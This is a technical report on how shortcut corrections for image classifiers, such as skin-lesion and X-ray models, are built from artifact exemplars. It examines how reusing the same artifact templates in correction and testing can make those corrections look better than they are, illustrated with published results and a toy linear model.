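# Testing a shortcut correction on the same artifact images that were used to build it

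## How are shortcut corrections built and tested with example artifacts?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label to an image. It learns its rule from labelled training images, but the labels don't indicate which part of an image matters. An artifact is a visible or measurable feature that has nothing to do with the task but correlates with a label in the training data. The network can use an artifact as a cue for that label and still score well. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut. Shortcut reliance is the degree to which the network's prediction depends on the artifact.

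Several real examples come from medical images. ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, contains pictures with rulers, band-aids and pen marks on the skin. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, noted that colourful band-aids appear only in the collection's benign mole class, so a network that treats a band-aid as evidence of harmlessness could miss a cancer. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, found another shortcut in X-rays of children's hands. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand, and because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the letter looks bigger next to a younger child's hand, so a network can estimate age from the letter's size.

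The running example is a skin-lesion classifier that has learned to treat a ruler beside the lesion as a sign of melanoma. Pahde and colleagues showed that networks trained on ISIC 2019 use rulers, but we assume for this example that a ruler pushes the prediction towards melanoma.

A correction is any change to the trained network meant to remove its reliance on the artifact. Most of the work discussed here starts from the finished network and a set of exemplars, because discarding every photograph with a ruler and retraining would also lose the lesions in those photographs and can take a lot of computation. An exemplar is one concrete instance of the artifact, such as a photograph with a ruler in it or the ruler cut out of that photograph. An exemplar becomes a template when someone pastes it into many images. A fixed drawing rule, such as printing a timestamp in one font in one corner,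 is also a template. Exemplars that look alike because they share a maker, a device or a drawing rule form one artifact style, so a clinic that buys all its rulers from one supplier contributes one style, however many photographs it takes.

### From example images to an artifact direction

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called activations. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) splits the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part turns an image x into m activations, written a(x). The second part, the head, turns those activations into the output, such as a score for melanoma. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and later layers respond to composite ones such as a whole band-aid, so the best place to split the network depends on the artifact.

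If the network has learned to detect rulers, adding a ruler to the picture should change a(x) in a fairly consistent way. The artifact direction h is a vector that represents this change. In most of this literature, h is a concept activation vector (CAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 to measure how strongly a network responds to a concept that people can name.

Fitting one takes two groups of images. Each photograph with a ruler gets the label t = 1 and each one without gets t = 0. The experimenter runs all of them through the first part of the network and records the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, then compute what they call a pattern-based CAV:

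h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

Here ā is the mean activation over all the images, t̄ is the mean label, and the sum runs over both groups. An activation gets a large positive entry in h if it tends to be above its average when a ruler is present, and an entry near zero if it varies regardless of rulers.

With yes-or-no labels the formula reduces to something simpler. Suppose there are n₊ images with a ruler and n₋ without, n in all. Then t − t̄ equals n₋/n for every ruler image and −n₊/n for every clean one. Putting these into the sum makes the overall mean ā cancel, which leaves

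h = (n₊n₋/n) · (ā₊ − ā₋)

where ā₊ and ā₋ are the mean activations of the two groups. So h points from the average clean image to the average ruler image. (Dividing the sum by n and by the variance of t removes the factor in front, and h is then exactly the difference of the means.) Take a made-up layer with just two activations. If the ruler images average (5, 2) and the clean ones (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0): the first activation carries the ruler and the second does not.

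The older method trains a linear classifier, often a support vector machine, to tell the two groups apart, and uses its weight vector as h. Because the weights are chosen to separate the groups, they also compensate for noise and unrelated features, and they can point well away from the change that the ruler itself causes. Dreyer and colleagues added known artifacts to images, recorded how the activations in the VGG-16 network moved, and compared that movement with each kind of CAV. On a scale where 100% means the same direction, the pattern-based vector scored over 90% and the classifier-based ones under 60%.

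Both recipes, though, respond to whatever distinguishes the first group of images from the second, which may include more than the ruler. When Anders and colleagues fitted a shirt-collar direction on photographs of men's faces, the direction seemed to pick up visible ears as well, probably because collars and uncovered ears tended to appear together in the examples. The choice of examples therefore determines what h represents and affects everything built on h.

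### Three ways to correct the network

The idea of correcting a network along such a direction goes back to the same paper by Anders and colleagues, who named their framework Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. Its simplest member is P-ClArC, where the P stands for "projective". It leaves the network's weights alone and inserts one extra step at the chosen layer. First scale h to length one and call the result v. Next compute v · a(x) for the clean images and average it; call the average c. This number says how much "ruler" a ruler-free picture normally registers. Then, for every image that the network is asked to judge, replace the activations by

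a′(x) = a(x) + (c − v · a(x)) v

and pass a′(x) on to the head. In the two-activation example v is (1, 0) and c is 1, so an image with activations (6, 3) becomes (1, 3). The ruler part drops to the clean average and the rest stays put.

In their ISIC experiment, Anders and colleagues used a support vector machine to find the direction for the band-aid artifact. Adding this direction to the activations of every image, at the deepest of the three layers they tried, raised the mean probability of "benign mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. P-ClArC brought it back to about 0.52.

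P-ClArC needs no further training, which makes it cheap, but the network also gets no opportunity to learn better cues. And it rests on a strong assumption, that nothing useful lies along v. Clean images pass through the extra step too, and if they differ from one another along v in ways that matter for the diagnosis, the step erases those differences. This can go badly wrong. In one of the tests by Dreyer and colleagues, with a hidden message in the pixel values of ISIC images as the artifact, P-ClArC took the accuracy of an EfficientNet network on clean images from 84.2% down to 19.7%. (ClArC also has an "augmentive" member, A-ClArC, which does the reverse. It adds the artifact direction to images during further training, so that the direction no longer predicts the label and the later layers learn to disregard it.)

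RR-ClArC, for "Right Reason ClArC", is the method that Dreyer and colleagues proposed themselves. It changes the weights by a short round of extra training, known as fine-tuning, with an additional penalty:

L = (∇ₐf̃(a(x)) · h)²

Here f̃ is the head, and its gradient ∇ₐf̃ lists, for each activation, how fast the output would change if that activation rose slightly. Multiplying the gradient by h gives the rate at which the output changes when the activations move a little in the "more ruler" direction. Squaring that rate penalizes a push towards melanoma and a push away from it equally. If the gradient in the toy example is (0.5, 0.1) and h is (4, 0), the product is 2 and the penalty is 4. During training, the penalty then pushes the 0.5 towards zero and has no effect on the 0.1.

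In RR-ClArC, all layers up to the cut must stay frozen during fine-tuning, since otherwise the activations would shift and h would no longer describe the ruler. The penalty can also target a single class. In a test with timestamps on photographs of tench, a kind of fish, Dreyer and colleagues penalised only the "tench" output, so that the model could still use digits to recognise the class "digital clock".

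The third correction, Right for the Right Reasons or RRR, comes from a 2017 paper by Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez, and it works on pixels. It needs a mask M for each training image, equal to 1 on the ruler and 0 elsewhere. During fine-tuning the method computes the gradient of the ordinary training loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only the part inside the mask, and penalises its squared size:

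L = ‖∇ₓL_CE ∘ M‖²

where L_CE is the ordinary loss and ∘ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A network with a small penalty is one whose loss hardly reacts to small changes in the ruler's pixels. Pahde and colleagues found the raw gradients too erratic and used a normalised version, which measures how far the gradient of the predicted class's score overlaps with the mask.

This formula does not use the artifact direction h, but someone has to draw the masks. *Reveal to Revise* automates this by tracing the score a(x) · h back to the pixels that produced it and turning the resulting heatmap into a mask. Some artifacts, however, have no specific location. When Dreyer and colleagues brightened the X-rays of one age group, the mask had to cover the whole image. RRR left VGG-16's accuracy on brightened images unchanged at 49.8%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7%.

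### The usual tests

Accuracy on an ordinary test set is a poor measure of whether a model relies on a shortcut, because the artifact usually correlates with the label there too. Anders and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits by tinting a fifth of the training images of one digit and leaving the others white. The networks scored about 99% on test images with the same mix of colours. When every test image was tinted, some networks fell to around 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten digits.

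The standard test therefore measures accuracy on two test sets, a clean one and a biased one (some papers call it "poisoned") into which the tester has inserted the artifact. A good correction raises accuracy on the biased set without lowering accuracy on the clean set by much. Timestamps and brightness shifts are easy to insert because the rule for generating them is known. For rulers and band-aids, Pahde and colleagues in *Reveal to Revise* cut the artifact out of a randomly chosen photograph that contains it and paste it onto the test images.

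They used RRR to correct VGG-16 for pen marks, then band-aids, then rulers. Before correction, the network scored 80.1% on the original test images and 68.7% with pasted rulers. After all three rounds, it scored 79.9% and 71.8%, so the gap shrank from 11.4 to 8.1 points. The remaining gap may not all come from shortcut reliance, since a pasted ruler can cover part of the lesion, which would lower accuracy even for a network that doesn't rely on rulers.

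A second measure is the fraction of the evidence for a prediction that comes from the artifact. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Adding up the shares inside the artifact's mask gives this fraction. For rulers in the experiment just described, it fell from 24.2% to 8.5%. This is harder to interpret than accuracy because RRR's loss term already pushes the network to ignore the masked pixels, so some of the drop is expected from the training itself. The two measures can also give different results. With band-aids, A-ClArC improved VGG-16's accuracy on the biased set from 71.5% to 73.1%, while the relevance on the band-aid hardly changed, from 45.5% to 42.8%. The second measure can't be used for a brightness shift, which has no separate region to add up.

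The TCAV score (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) uses the artifact direction directly. For each image it takes the same product as RR-ClArC, gradient times h, but looks only at whether the result is positive. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe the original form, which collects these signs over the images of one class. The correction papers collect them over the images that contain the artifact:

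TCAV = (number of artifact images with ∇ₐf̃(a(x)) · h > 0) / (number of artifact images)

A score near 1 means that moving towards "more ruler" nearly always raises the melanoma output, and a score near 0 means that it nearly always lowers it. The target for a corrected network is around 0.5, where there is no consistent effect. As Dreyer and colleagues point out, the score ignores the size of the effect. A network that reacts to rulers very weakly but always upwards scores 1, while one that reacts strongly, upwards on half the images and downwards on the other half, scores 0.5. They therefore also report the size of the sensitivity.

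A correction can also be tested without pasting in artifacts, by using a natural subset, which consists of test images that already contained the artifact when they were taken. Dreyer and colleagues did this for a hair-colour classifier that had learned to associate shirt collars with dark hair, selecting the test photographs in which the person wears a collar. The skin-lesion equivalent would be photographs in which a ruler really lay on the skin, at whatever angle and under whatever light. Such photographs have no matching copy without the ruler, so a change in accuracy may come from the patients or the clinic rather than the ruler.

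Pasting is attractive because it provides the twin, the same lesion with and without a ruler. But the handiest source of rulers to paste is the set of photographs the experimenter has already collected to fit h. Anders and colleagues ran into the extreme case, in which h itself served as the test artifact, and warned that undoing it was not sufficient evidence for their method. A pasted ruler raises a similar but less obvious problem. If the ruler on the test images is the one that defined h, a good score shows only that the correction suppresses that ruler. A ruler of another colour, scale or make may still push the network towards predicting melanoma.

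## At which points do correction and test share the same artifact?

A ruler on a biased test image can be related to the rulers used to build h in several ways, the most obvious being identical pixels. This report uses "template leakage", which is not an established term, for any sharing of artifact exemplars, or of things derived from them, between building a correction and testing it. It differs from ordinary leakage, where test images slip into the training set, because it can occur even when every lesion in the test set is new to the network and only the ruler is reused.

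The sharing can happen at six points:

- The same pixels or the same drawing rule produce the artifact on both sides.
- The test patches come from the photographs that the experimenter used to fit h.
- The test exemplars come from other photographs but have the same style.
- The procedure that located the artifact for the correction also cuts out the test patches.
- The direction h that guided the correction serves again as the measure of success.
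- The experimenter picks the strength or the layer of the correction on validation images that carry the test template.

A test can still be informative if it shares some material with the correction. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, fitted each artifact direction only on training images of the one class that carried the artifact, then inserted the artifact into test images of every class. A correction that passes this test has carried over to new images and other classes, though it has not been tested on a new artifact.

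### One drawing rule on both sides

The clearest published case is the brightness shift that Dreyer and colleagues applied to X-rays of children's hands. They replaced every pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 255, by

π(v) = min(255, (1 − α)·v + α·255), with α = 0.3

which moves each pixel 30% of the way to white. A dark grey of 100 becomes 146.5. The rule has no random part. It brightened a fifth of the training images of one age group, those images supplied the "with artifact" examples for h, and the same rule then brightened the whole biased test set. A scanner that overexposes by half as much, or that brightens the centre more than the edges, appears nowhere in the experiment.

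Correction and test can share a rule for generating the artifact while its appearance varies. For a controlled experiment in *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues wrote the words "Clever Hans" onto 10% of the melanoma images, each time with a random size, position and rotation, and later onto every image of the biased test set. The artifact's pixels can differ from image to image, so a correction can't succeed by suppressing one corner of the picture. But the correction isn't tested on any other kind of lettering.

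Drawing their own artifacts gives researchers the ground truth. They know which images carry the artifact and which pixels it occupies, and they can compare the same image with and without it. The comparison of pattern-based and classifier-based vectors depended on such pairs. Researchers cannot compute the true change in activations for a ruler that lay on the skin when the photograph was taken, because they have no copy of that image without the ruler.

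Drawing the artifact also lets the experimenter make sure that there is a shortcut to remove. Dreyer and colleagues found that some networks picked up an artifact more readily than others, so they varied the share of images that contained it. They hid a message in 8% of the melanoma images for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 but in 12.5% for ResNet-18. For the timestamp, they stamped half of the tench photographs, then stamped another 0.1% of images from all classes and relabelled those as "tench". This is a sensible way to compare corrections, but it makes the shortcut in these experiments unusually strong and uniform.

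### Reveal to Revise, from photograph to test patch

The relationship between correction and test is harder to trace with natural artifacts. *Reveal to Revise* is the best paper for tracing it because Pahde and colleagues automated every step from finding a band-aid to testing its removal.

The first step is to find photographs that contain the artifact. One technique clusters the network's explanations for its predictions and looks for outlying groups, such as moles that the network classifies by their band-aids. Another collects the images in which a given internal feature mattered most to the prediction. A person then looks at the results and decides which groups show an artifact. The selected photographs become the "with artifact" examples, and h comes from a linear classifier fitted on these and other images.

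They then use h to make masks of the band-aids. The same masks determine which pixels RRR penalises, the area in which they measure relevance, and the outline of the patch that they cut from a randomly chosen photograph and paste into clean test images.

Pahde and colleagues do not state which part of each dataset supplied the randomly chosen photographs from which they cut the pasted patches. They split each dataset into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and used the training part both to train the network and to detect and unlearn the artifact. If they cut patches only from test photographs, none came from an image used to fit h. If they drew from the whole collection at random, about eight in ten came from the training part. Their pseudocode passes both the training data and the masks of the photographs used to fit h to the evaluation step, but the experiments used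 a separate test set, so the pseudocode is a sketch and does not show where the patches came from. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues cut patches from "known artifact samples" with the masks from *Reveal to Revise*, again without naming the split. Neither paper gives grounds for saying that any patches came from the images used to fit h.

The correction and the test definitely share the same localisation, and this matters whichever photographs the patches came from. Suppose h responds to a ruler's tick marks but not to its white plastic body. The mask covers the tick marks, RRR teaches the network to ignore them, and the test pastes them onto clean skin. If the network also uses the white body as a cue, both the correction and the test miss it.

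*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that masks can miss parts of an artifact in this way. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues drew a black circle around skin lesions, like the view through a microscope, so that they knew the exact area it occupied. They then located the circle with CAVs from different layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and measured how much each estimated mask overlapped the true one (the area both cover, divided by the area at least one covers). The overlap was consistently low because the networks responded mainly to the border of the circle. A patch cut with such a mask would have been a thin rim. Pahde and colleagues also call automated evaluation with estimated masks "error-prone" in *Navigating Neural Space*.

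Pahde and colleagues point out in *Reveal to Revise* that masks made once can be reused for every network under study. This saves work, but it also spreads any error in the masks to every network. If VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 share a set of masks, agreement between their results doesn't show that the masks captured the whole band-aid.

### Large gains on text, small gains on band-aids

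The accuracies in *Reveal to Revise* look very different for the drawn text and the pasted band-aids. The table gives percentages for three combinations of network and correction. (A-ClArC is the variant that adds the artifact direction during further training.)

| Network and correction | Artifact | Original test set, before | Biased test set, before | Biased test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
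| EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC | text | 90.8 | 30.2 | 79.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC | band-aid | 85.4 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-18, RRR | text | 89.5 | 35.6 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-18, RRR | band-aid | 83.3 | 76.8 | 77.1 |
| VGG-16, P-ClArC | text | 86.9 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| VGG-16, P-ClArC | band-aid | 80.1 | 71.5 | 73.0 |

These results don't show whether using the same drawing rule in correction and test makes the corrections look better than they are on drawn text. The text and the band-aid also differ in strength, in origin and in how they got into the test images, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sharing. Before any correction, the text lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by 60.6 points and the band-aid lowered it by 5.3, so the band-aid left far less room for a gain. Covered lesions may also account for part of those 5.3 points. The test set holds only about 2,500 images, so an accuracy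 near 80% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, and ResNet-18's gain of 0.3 points on band-aids is hard to tell from no gain at all.

A correction can fail even when its test uses the same template, as the VGG-16 rows show. P-ClArC left accuracy on the text-bearing images at 19.1%, A-ClArC reached 21.0%, and RRR, the best of the methods on this network, reached 32.4%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the text was too strong a signal for VGG-16, and that retraining its last layers was not enough for it to learn other cues.

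Whether a correction succeeds can also depend on the measure. A-ClArC raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the text images by 49 points, but the share of relevance on the text also rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Pahde and colleagues' explanation is that ClArC methods encourage the network to develop alternatives to the artifact rather than directly penalising its use.

### Other photographs with the same look

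Test examples can come from photographs that were not used in the correction and still resemble those that were. In their hair-colour experiment, for example, Dreyer and colleagues fitted h on shirt collars in the training set and tested on natural collar photographs from the test set. RR-ClArC improved accuracy on those test photographs.

It is less clear how much the test collars differed from the training collars. All the pictures come from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. The experimenters took a random 10% and added every remaining picture tagged "wearing necktie". The final subset has about 33,500 pictures, so roughly 13,000 must have been added because of the necktie tag. That probably tilts both the training and the test collars towards dress shirts. The tag doesn't record the garment, so it is impossible to tell how many collar styles there are, or whether the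 test contained a style that was missing from the training set.

Splitting a collection at random by image makes this kind of sharing almost certain. For example, a clinic with its own brand of ruler might contribute five photographs to a skin-lesion collection that is then split into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. If one of the five lands in the test part, the chance that none of the other four lands in the training part is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The same brand of ruler will therefore almost always appear in the training images too, even though the photographs show different patients.

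The way researchers collect exemplars can narrow the range of artifact styles before any split. *Reveal to Revise* uses the network's own responses to select candidates. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* makes the search iterative. Pahde and colleagues fit a first direction h on a few known examples, score every image by h · a(x), inspect the high-scoring images, correct the labels and fit again. This finds artifacts that annotators missed. The highest-scoring examples they show from the photographs without a ruler label and the X-rays without a pacemaker label do contain the artifact. But an image whose ruler barely moves the activations along h gets a low score and may never be inspected. That ruler would then be missing from both the correction and any test set built from the finished labels.

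### The penalised direction as the measure of success

In RR-ClArC, the correction and the test share a quantity rather than an image. The penalty and the TCAV score that Dreyer and colleagues report afterwards both depend on the product of the gradient and h, with the same h. They also report TCAV sensitivity, the average absolute value of that product over the images with the artifact. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the square of the product towards zero, and the evaluation then measures whether the product is small.

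The images differ, so a low value does show that the training carried over. It can't show that h was the right direction to penalise. Their results for the hidden message in skin-lesion images make the difference visible:

| Network | TCAV score, before → after | TCAV sensitivity, before → after | Clean accuracy after | Biased accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.84 → 0.49 | 3.68 → 0.12 | 74.3% | 34.9% → 57.0% |
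| ResNet-18 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 8.19 → 0.11 | 78.5% | 56.8% → 71.2% |

For VGG-16, the TCAV score is almost exactly the ideal 0.5 and the sensitivity has dropped by 97%, yet the corrected network is still 17.3 points less accurate on images with the message than on clean ones. The message overwrites the three lowest bits of each pixel value, changing it by at most 7 out of 255, so lost image detail may explain a little of this gap. The rest suggests that the message still affects the prediction in some way that the measure along h does not capture. ResNet-18 has a worse TCAV score but a remaining gap of only 7.3 points.

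Dreyer and colleagues compare methods mainly by accuracy, and accuracy on the biased set does not involve the artifact direction h. They use TCAV as supporting evidence, but it is weak support for RR-ClArC in particular, because RR-ClArC is the only method in the comparison that trains on the dot product of the gradient and h, which TCAV also uses.

### A separate direction for each image

*Navigating Neural Space* offers a partial remedy. Instead of measuring sensitivity along the h that the correction used, Pahde and colleagues compute a new direction for every test image:

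h_gt(x) = a(x with artifact) − a(x)

The correction still uses the fitted h, but the score afterwards depends on h_gt, the change that the artifact causes in that image's activations. Errors in a badly fitted h are therefore no longer hidden.

In the earlier two-activation example, h was (4, 0). Suppose one ruler moves an image's activations by (4, 3), because it also triggers the second activation. After RR-ClArC, the gradient might be (0, 0.5). Its dot product with h is 0, a perfect result, but its dot product with (4, 3) is 1.5, so a small step towards this ruler still raises the melanoma score.

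The published scores hint that it matters in practice whether a correction is tested along h or along per-image directions. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues report ΔTCAV, the distance between the TCAV score and 0.5, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is the worst value. For EfficientNet-B0 and the brightness shift on hand X-rays, RR-ClArC with a pattern-based h lowered ΔTCAV along the per-image directions from 0.46 to 0.37, so about 87% of the images still reacted in the same direction. Dreyer and colleagues had run the same correction on the same type of network and artifact, but measured along h itself. Their TCAV scores of 0.90 before and 0.53 after correspond to a ΔTCAV of 0.40 and 0.03. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams (with several members in common) trained their networks separately, and Pahde and colleagues used a penalty weight a thousand times smaller,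 so their correction may have been weaker. Biased accuracy, which rose to 61% in one experiment and to 70.3% in the other, also suggests this.

For band-aids on EfficientNet-B0, the correction in *Navigating Neural Space* improved ΔTCAV from 0.20 to 0.14, but accuracy fell by three points on both the clean and the biased images, so the gap between them stayed at five points. The model's reaction to the band-aid, as measured along a per-image direction, can therefore weaken without any gain in accuracy.

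The remedy is only partial because someone has to produce "x with artifact". The original drawing rule adds the brightness shift and the timestamp. For band-aids, rulers and pen marks, Pahde and colleagues paste in patches cut with the CAV-based masks. Although h_gt doesn't depend on how well h fits the artifact, it still depends on which artifact the experimenters chose, how they located it and possibly which photographs it came from. For example, if every pasted ruler is of one brand, each h_gt describes the effect of that brand on a different patient's skin.

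### Choosing the strength of the correction

A template can also enter a correction through the choice of a setting. RRR and RR-ClArC add a penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary training loss, and the right λ is not known in advance. Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 values for RR-ClArC, from 50 to a trillion, and kept the one that did best on the validation set. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues chose λ for RRR this way, and for the ClArC methods they chose the layer. *Navigating Neural Space* does the same with a narrower range.

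Choosing λ and the layer on validation data is standard and keeps the test images out of the choice. It prevents the choice from being fitted to the test artifact only if the validation images carry a different artifact, or none. According to Dreyer and colleagues, a larger λ raises accuracy on the biased images up to a turning point, after which the penalty starts to damage the network. If the validation images carry the same template as the test images, the search finds the turning point for that template. A different ruler might have needed a stronger penalty or a different layer.

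Neither team states whether the validation images used to choose λ carried the inserted artifact. Indirect evidence from one of the papers, by Dreyer and colleagues, suggests that the choice did take the artifact into account. The λ they selected for ResNet-18 on the hand X-rays lowered clean accuracy from 75.1% to 71.1% and raised biased accuracy from 46.3% to 74.2%. If they had looked only at clean validation images, they would presumably have chosen a weaker penalty. They also report choosing between stages of training for the timestamp experiment by how strongly the networks reacted to the artifact on the validation set, so validation images with timestamps must have existed.

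### The protocols of 2024 and 2025

The newer work covers more kinds of data, but its main tests still use artifacts that the researchers made themselves. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues added a different artifact to each of four medical datasets: they drew the microscope circle on melanoma images, put timestamps on endoscopy pictures, brightened chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and added static noise to the first second of one channel in heart recordings. They inserted each artifact into a share of the samples of one class, corrected the network, and then inserted the same artifact into test samples from all classes.

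Their main comparison of corrections covers the first three of these, on ResNet-50, and avoids several kinds of sharing. It uses no cut-out patches, and RRR receives the true masks instead of masks derived from h. The correction and the test still share the drawing rule, and the ΔTCAV score again represents the artifact by a CAV. For natural artifacts such as rulers and pacemakers, Pahde and colleagues mention that their masks can be used to copy the located artifact onto clean images. The correction and the test would then share the localisation again.

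The same comparison includes Reactive P-ClArC, a method from *Reactive Model Correction*, a 2024 paper by Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues. To leave clean images unaffected, it applies the projection step only to images that meet a condition, for instance that the CAV detects the artifact in them. On the skin-lesion images, it kept clean accuracy at 87%.

However, the method uses the CAV both to define what the correction removes and to decide whether to apply it. A test artifact drawn by the familiar rule should trigger the correction reliably, but an unfamiliar ruler might not, in which case the network would treat the image exactly as it did before the correction. A test on the original template can't reveal this failure because it includes no unfamiliar artifacts.

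The results for reactive P-ClArC also give another reason to be careful with scores along a CAV:

| Inserted artifact | Clean accuracy | Biased accuracy | ΔTCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope circle on skin lesions | 87% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Timestamp on endoscopy pictures | 97% | 92% | 0.11 |
| Brightness on chest X-rays | 81% | 76% | 0.30 |

The network with by far the largest accuracy gap has the lowest ΔTCAV, which should indicate the least reliance. Some of that 27-point gap may arise because the black surround hides skin. ΔTCAV also ignores the size of the network's response, so the two columns need not agree. But ranking the three corrections by the last column alone would nearly reverse their order by accuracy gap.

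### The tests side by side

The table below shows whether the correction and each test in these papers share the artifact at each of the six points. "Yes" means that the published description shows they do, "no" that it shows they don't, and "open" that it shows neither. "Likely" means that the correction and the test both draw on one photo collection that does not record styles. The localisation column covers only the artifact on the test images, not the masks used to measure relevance.

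| Test | Same pixels or drawing rule | Patches from the images behind h | Same style, other images | Same localisation cuts the patches | Same h measures success | Same template in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reveal to Revise*, drawn text | yes | no | yes | no | no | open |
| *Reveal to Revise*, natural artifacts pasted in | open | open | likely | yes | no | open |
| *From Hope to Safety*, inserted artifacts | yes | no | yes | no | yes | open |
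| *From Hope to Safety*, collars | no | no | likely | no | yes | open |
| *Navigating Neural Space*, inserted artifacts | yes | no | yes | no | no, per-image direction | open |
| *Navigating Neural Space*, natural artifacts pasted in | open | open | likely | yes | no, per-image direction | open |
| *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, inserted artifacts | yes | no | yes | no | open | open |

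## Why can a shared template make a correction look better than it is?

A ruler pasted into a test image has features that all rulers share, such as evenly spaced marks, and features of its own, such as its colour, its width and the corner of the picture it sits in. An artifact direction fitted on that ruler mixes the two kinds.

The small linear model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how differently a correction built on such a direction can treat the tested ruler and a new one.

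### One ruler in two parts

Suppose that pasting a ruler of style t into an image shifts the activations at the chosen layer by

d_t = m + u_t

where m is the same for every style and u_t belongs to style t alone. Write A for the squared length of m and B for the squared length of each u_t, and let all these vectors be orthogonal, so that the dot product of any two of them is zero. The head is linear and reads only m: its weight vector points along m, and it ignores everything else.

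An experimenter collects exemplars of K styles, equally many of each, and fits a pattern-based CAV. Since that is the difference between the average ruler image and the average clean image, the result (if the two groups differ only in the rulers) is

h = m + (u₁ + … + u_K)/K

with squared length A + B/K. P-ClArC, the correction that projects the artifact direction out, replaces each image's component along h with the clean average. That average is the same for an image and its copy with a ruler, so it cancels in the comparison. The ruler's shift becomes

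d′ = d − (d · h / |h|²) h

For a style used to build h, the dot product d · h is A + B/K, which equals the squared length of h. The correction therefore subtracts all of h, including all of m. The head's output depends only on m, so this ruler no longer affects it, however many styles the experimenter used.

A new style has a u that is orthogonal to everything in h, so d · h is only A. The correction subtracts the fraction A/(A + B/K) of h, and the share of the original effect that survives is

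1 − A/(A + B/K) = B/(KA + B)

With A = 0.3 and B = 0.7, and a ruler that originally raised the melanoma logit (the raw score before its conversion to a probability) by 2.0, the model gives:

| Styles used to fit h | Logit effect of a fitted style after correction | Share of the effect left for a new style | Logit effect of a new style after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 32% | 0.64 |
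| 10 | 0 | 19% | 0.38 |

Three activations are enough to check the first row. In this example, m is (0.55, 0, 0), the first ruler's own part is (0, 0.84, 0) and the second ruler's own part is (0, 0, 0.84). The first ruler shifts the activations by (0.55, 0.84, 0). This shift equals h, so the correction removes all of it. The second ruler shifts them by (0.55, 0, 0.84). The dot product of this shift with h is 0.3, so the correction subtracts 0.3 times h and leaves about (0.38, −0.25, 0.84). The shift in the first activation, the only one the head reads, drops from 0.55 to about 0.38, or 70% of its original value.

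Such a difference can change a diagnosis. Suppose the network gives a lesion a 30% chance of being melanoma when there is no ruler in the image. Before the correction, adding either ruler would raise that to 76%. Afterwards, the tested ruler leaves it at 30%, but the other ruler still raises it to 63%. With a 50% threshold for diagnosing melanoma, the correction fixes the error on the biased test set but not at a clinic with different rulers.

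K is the number of styles, not photographs, and an uneven mixture of styles is not much better than a single style. If 80% of the exemplars show one brand and 5% show each of four others, about 60% of the effect survives for a new brand, compared with 32% for an even mixture of the five. A test can hide this completely if its patches come from the five brands in the same proportions. The correction then slightly overshoots on the common brand (−0.28) and undershoots on the rare ones (1.1), so the average effect over the whole test set is exactly zero.

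### When the network relies on one particular ruler

If the head reads only u₁, the part that belongs to the first ruler, the network's response to that ruler is again 2.0, but its response to other rulers is zero, so it has no general ruler shortcut.

When h is fitted on the first ruler alone, the correction still removes that ruler's effect. But a new ruler also has a component along h, because both contain m. The correction therefore subtracts 0.3 times h from the activations, and because h includes u₁, the image ends up with less u₁ than it had without any ruler. The head's output changes by −0.3 times the original effect, or −0.6. The new ruler was harmless before the correction but now lowers the melanoma score, which is the more dangerous direction here. Yet a test on the first ruler gives a perfect result.

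Using more styles doesn't solve the problem. With five, h contains only a fifth of u₁, so the first ruler keeps 80% of its effect (1.6) and the other four rulers go from 0 to −0.4. The test would now reveal the problem, but only if the experimenter looks at each style separately, because the five effects again average to zero.

Something similar happens in a real network, except that the correction adds an absent feature instead of subtracting it. Dreyer and colleagues looked at classes such as "digital clock", whose outputs rise strongly when a photograph gets a timestamp. P-ClArC made ResNet-18 more accurate on these classes. They attribute this to the projection step, which moves every image to the same level along h and so adds the timestamp direction to images that have less of it than average. The step depends on an image's position along h, regardless of what caused that position.

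The test on the shared ruler can also give the right answer. If the head weights m and u₁ in the same proportion as they occur in h, the correction removes the effect of every ruler, including new ones. Before the correction, such a network would respond to the first ruler by 2.0 and to any other by 0.6. Afterwards, it would not respond to any of them.

Which case applies depends on how the network learned the shortcut. Gradient descent changes the weights of a linear head in proportion to the activations of the training images, so features that appear in every ruler image gain more weight than features that appear in a few. A network trained with only one drawn timestamp should end up near the proportional case, where a shared template does little harm. A network trained on photographs from many clinics learned from many kinds of ruler that share only m, so it should come closer to the head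 that uses only m. The largest hidden failures would then occur when the network learned from many rulers and the experimenter fits h on one. This is only a rough guide, because real heads start from pre-trained weights and usually have more than one layer.

### Where the linear model breaks down

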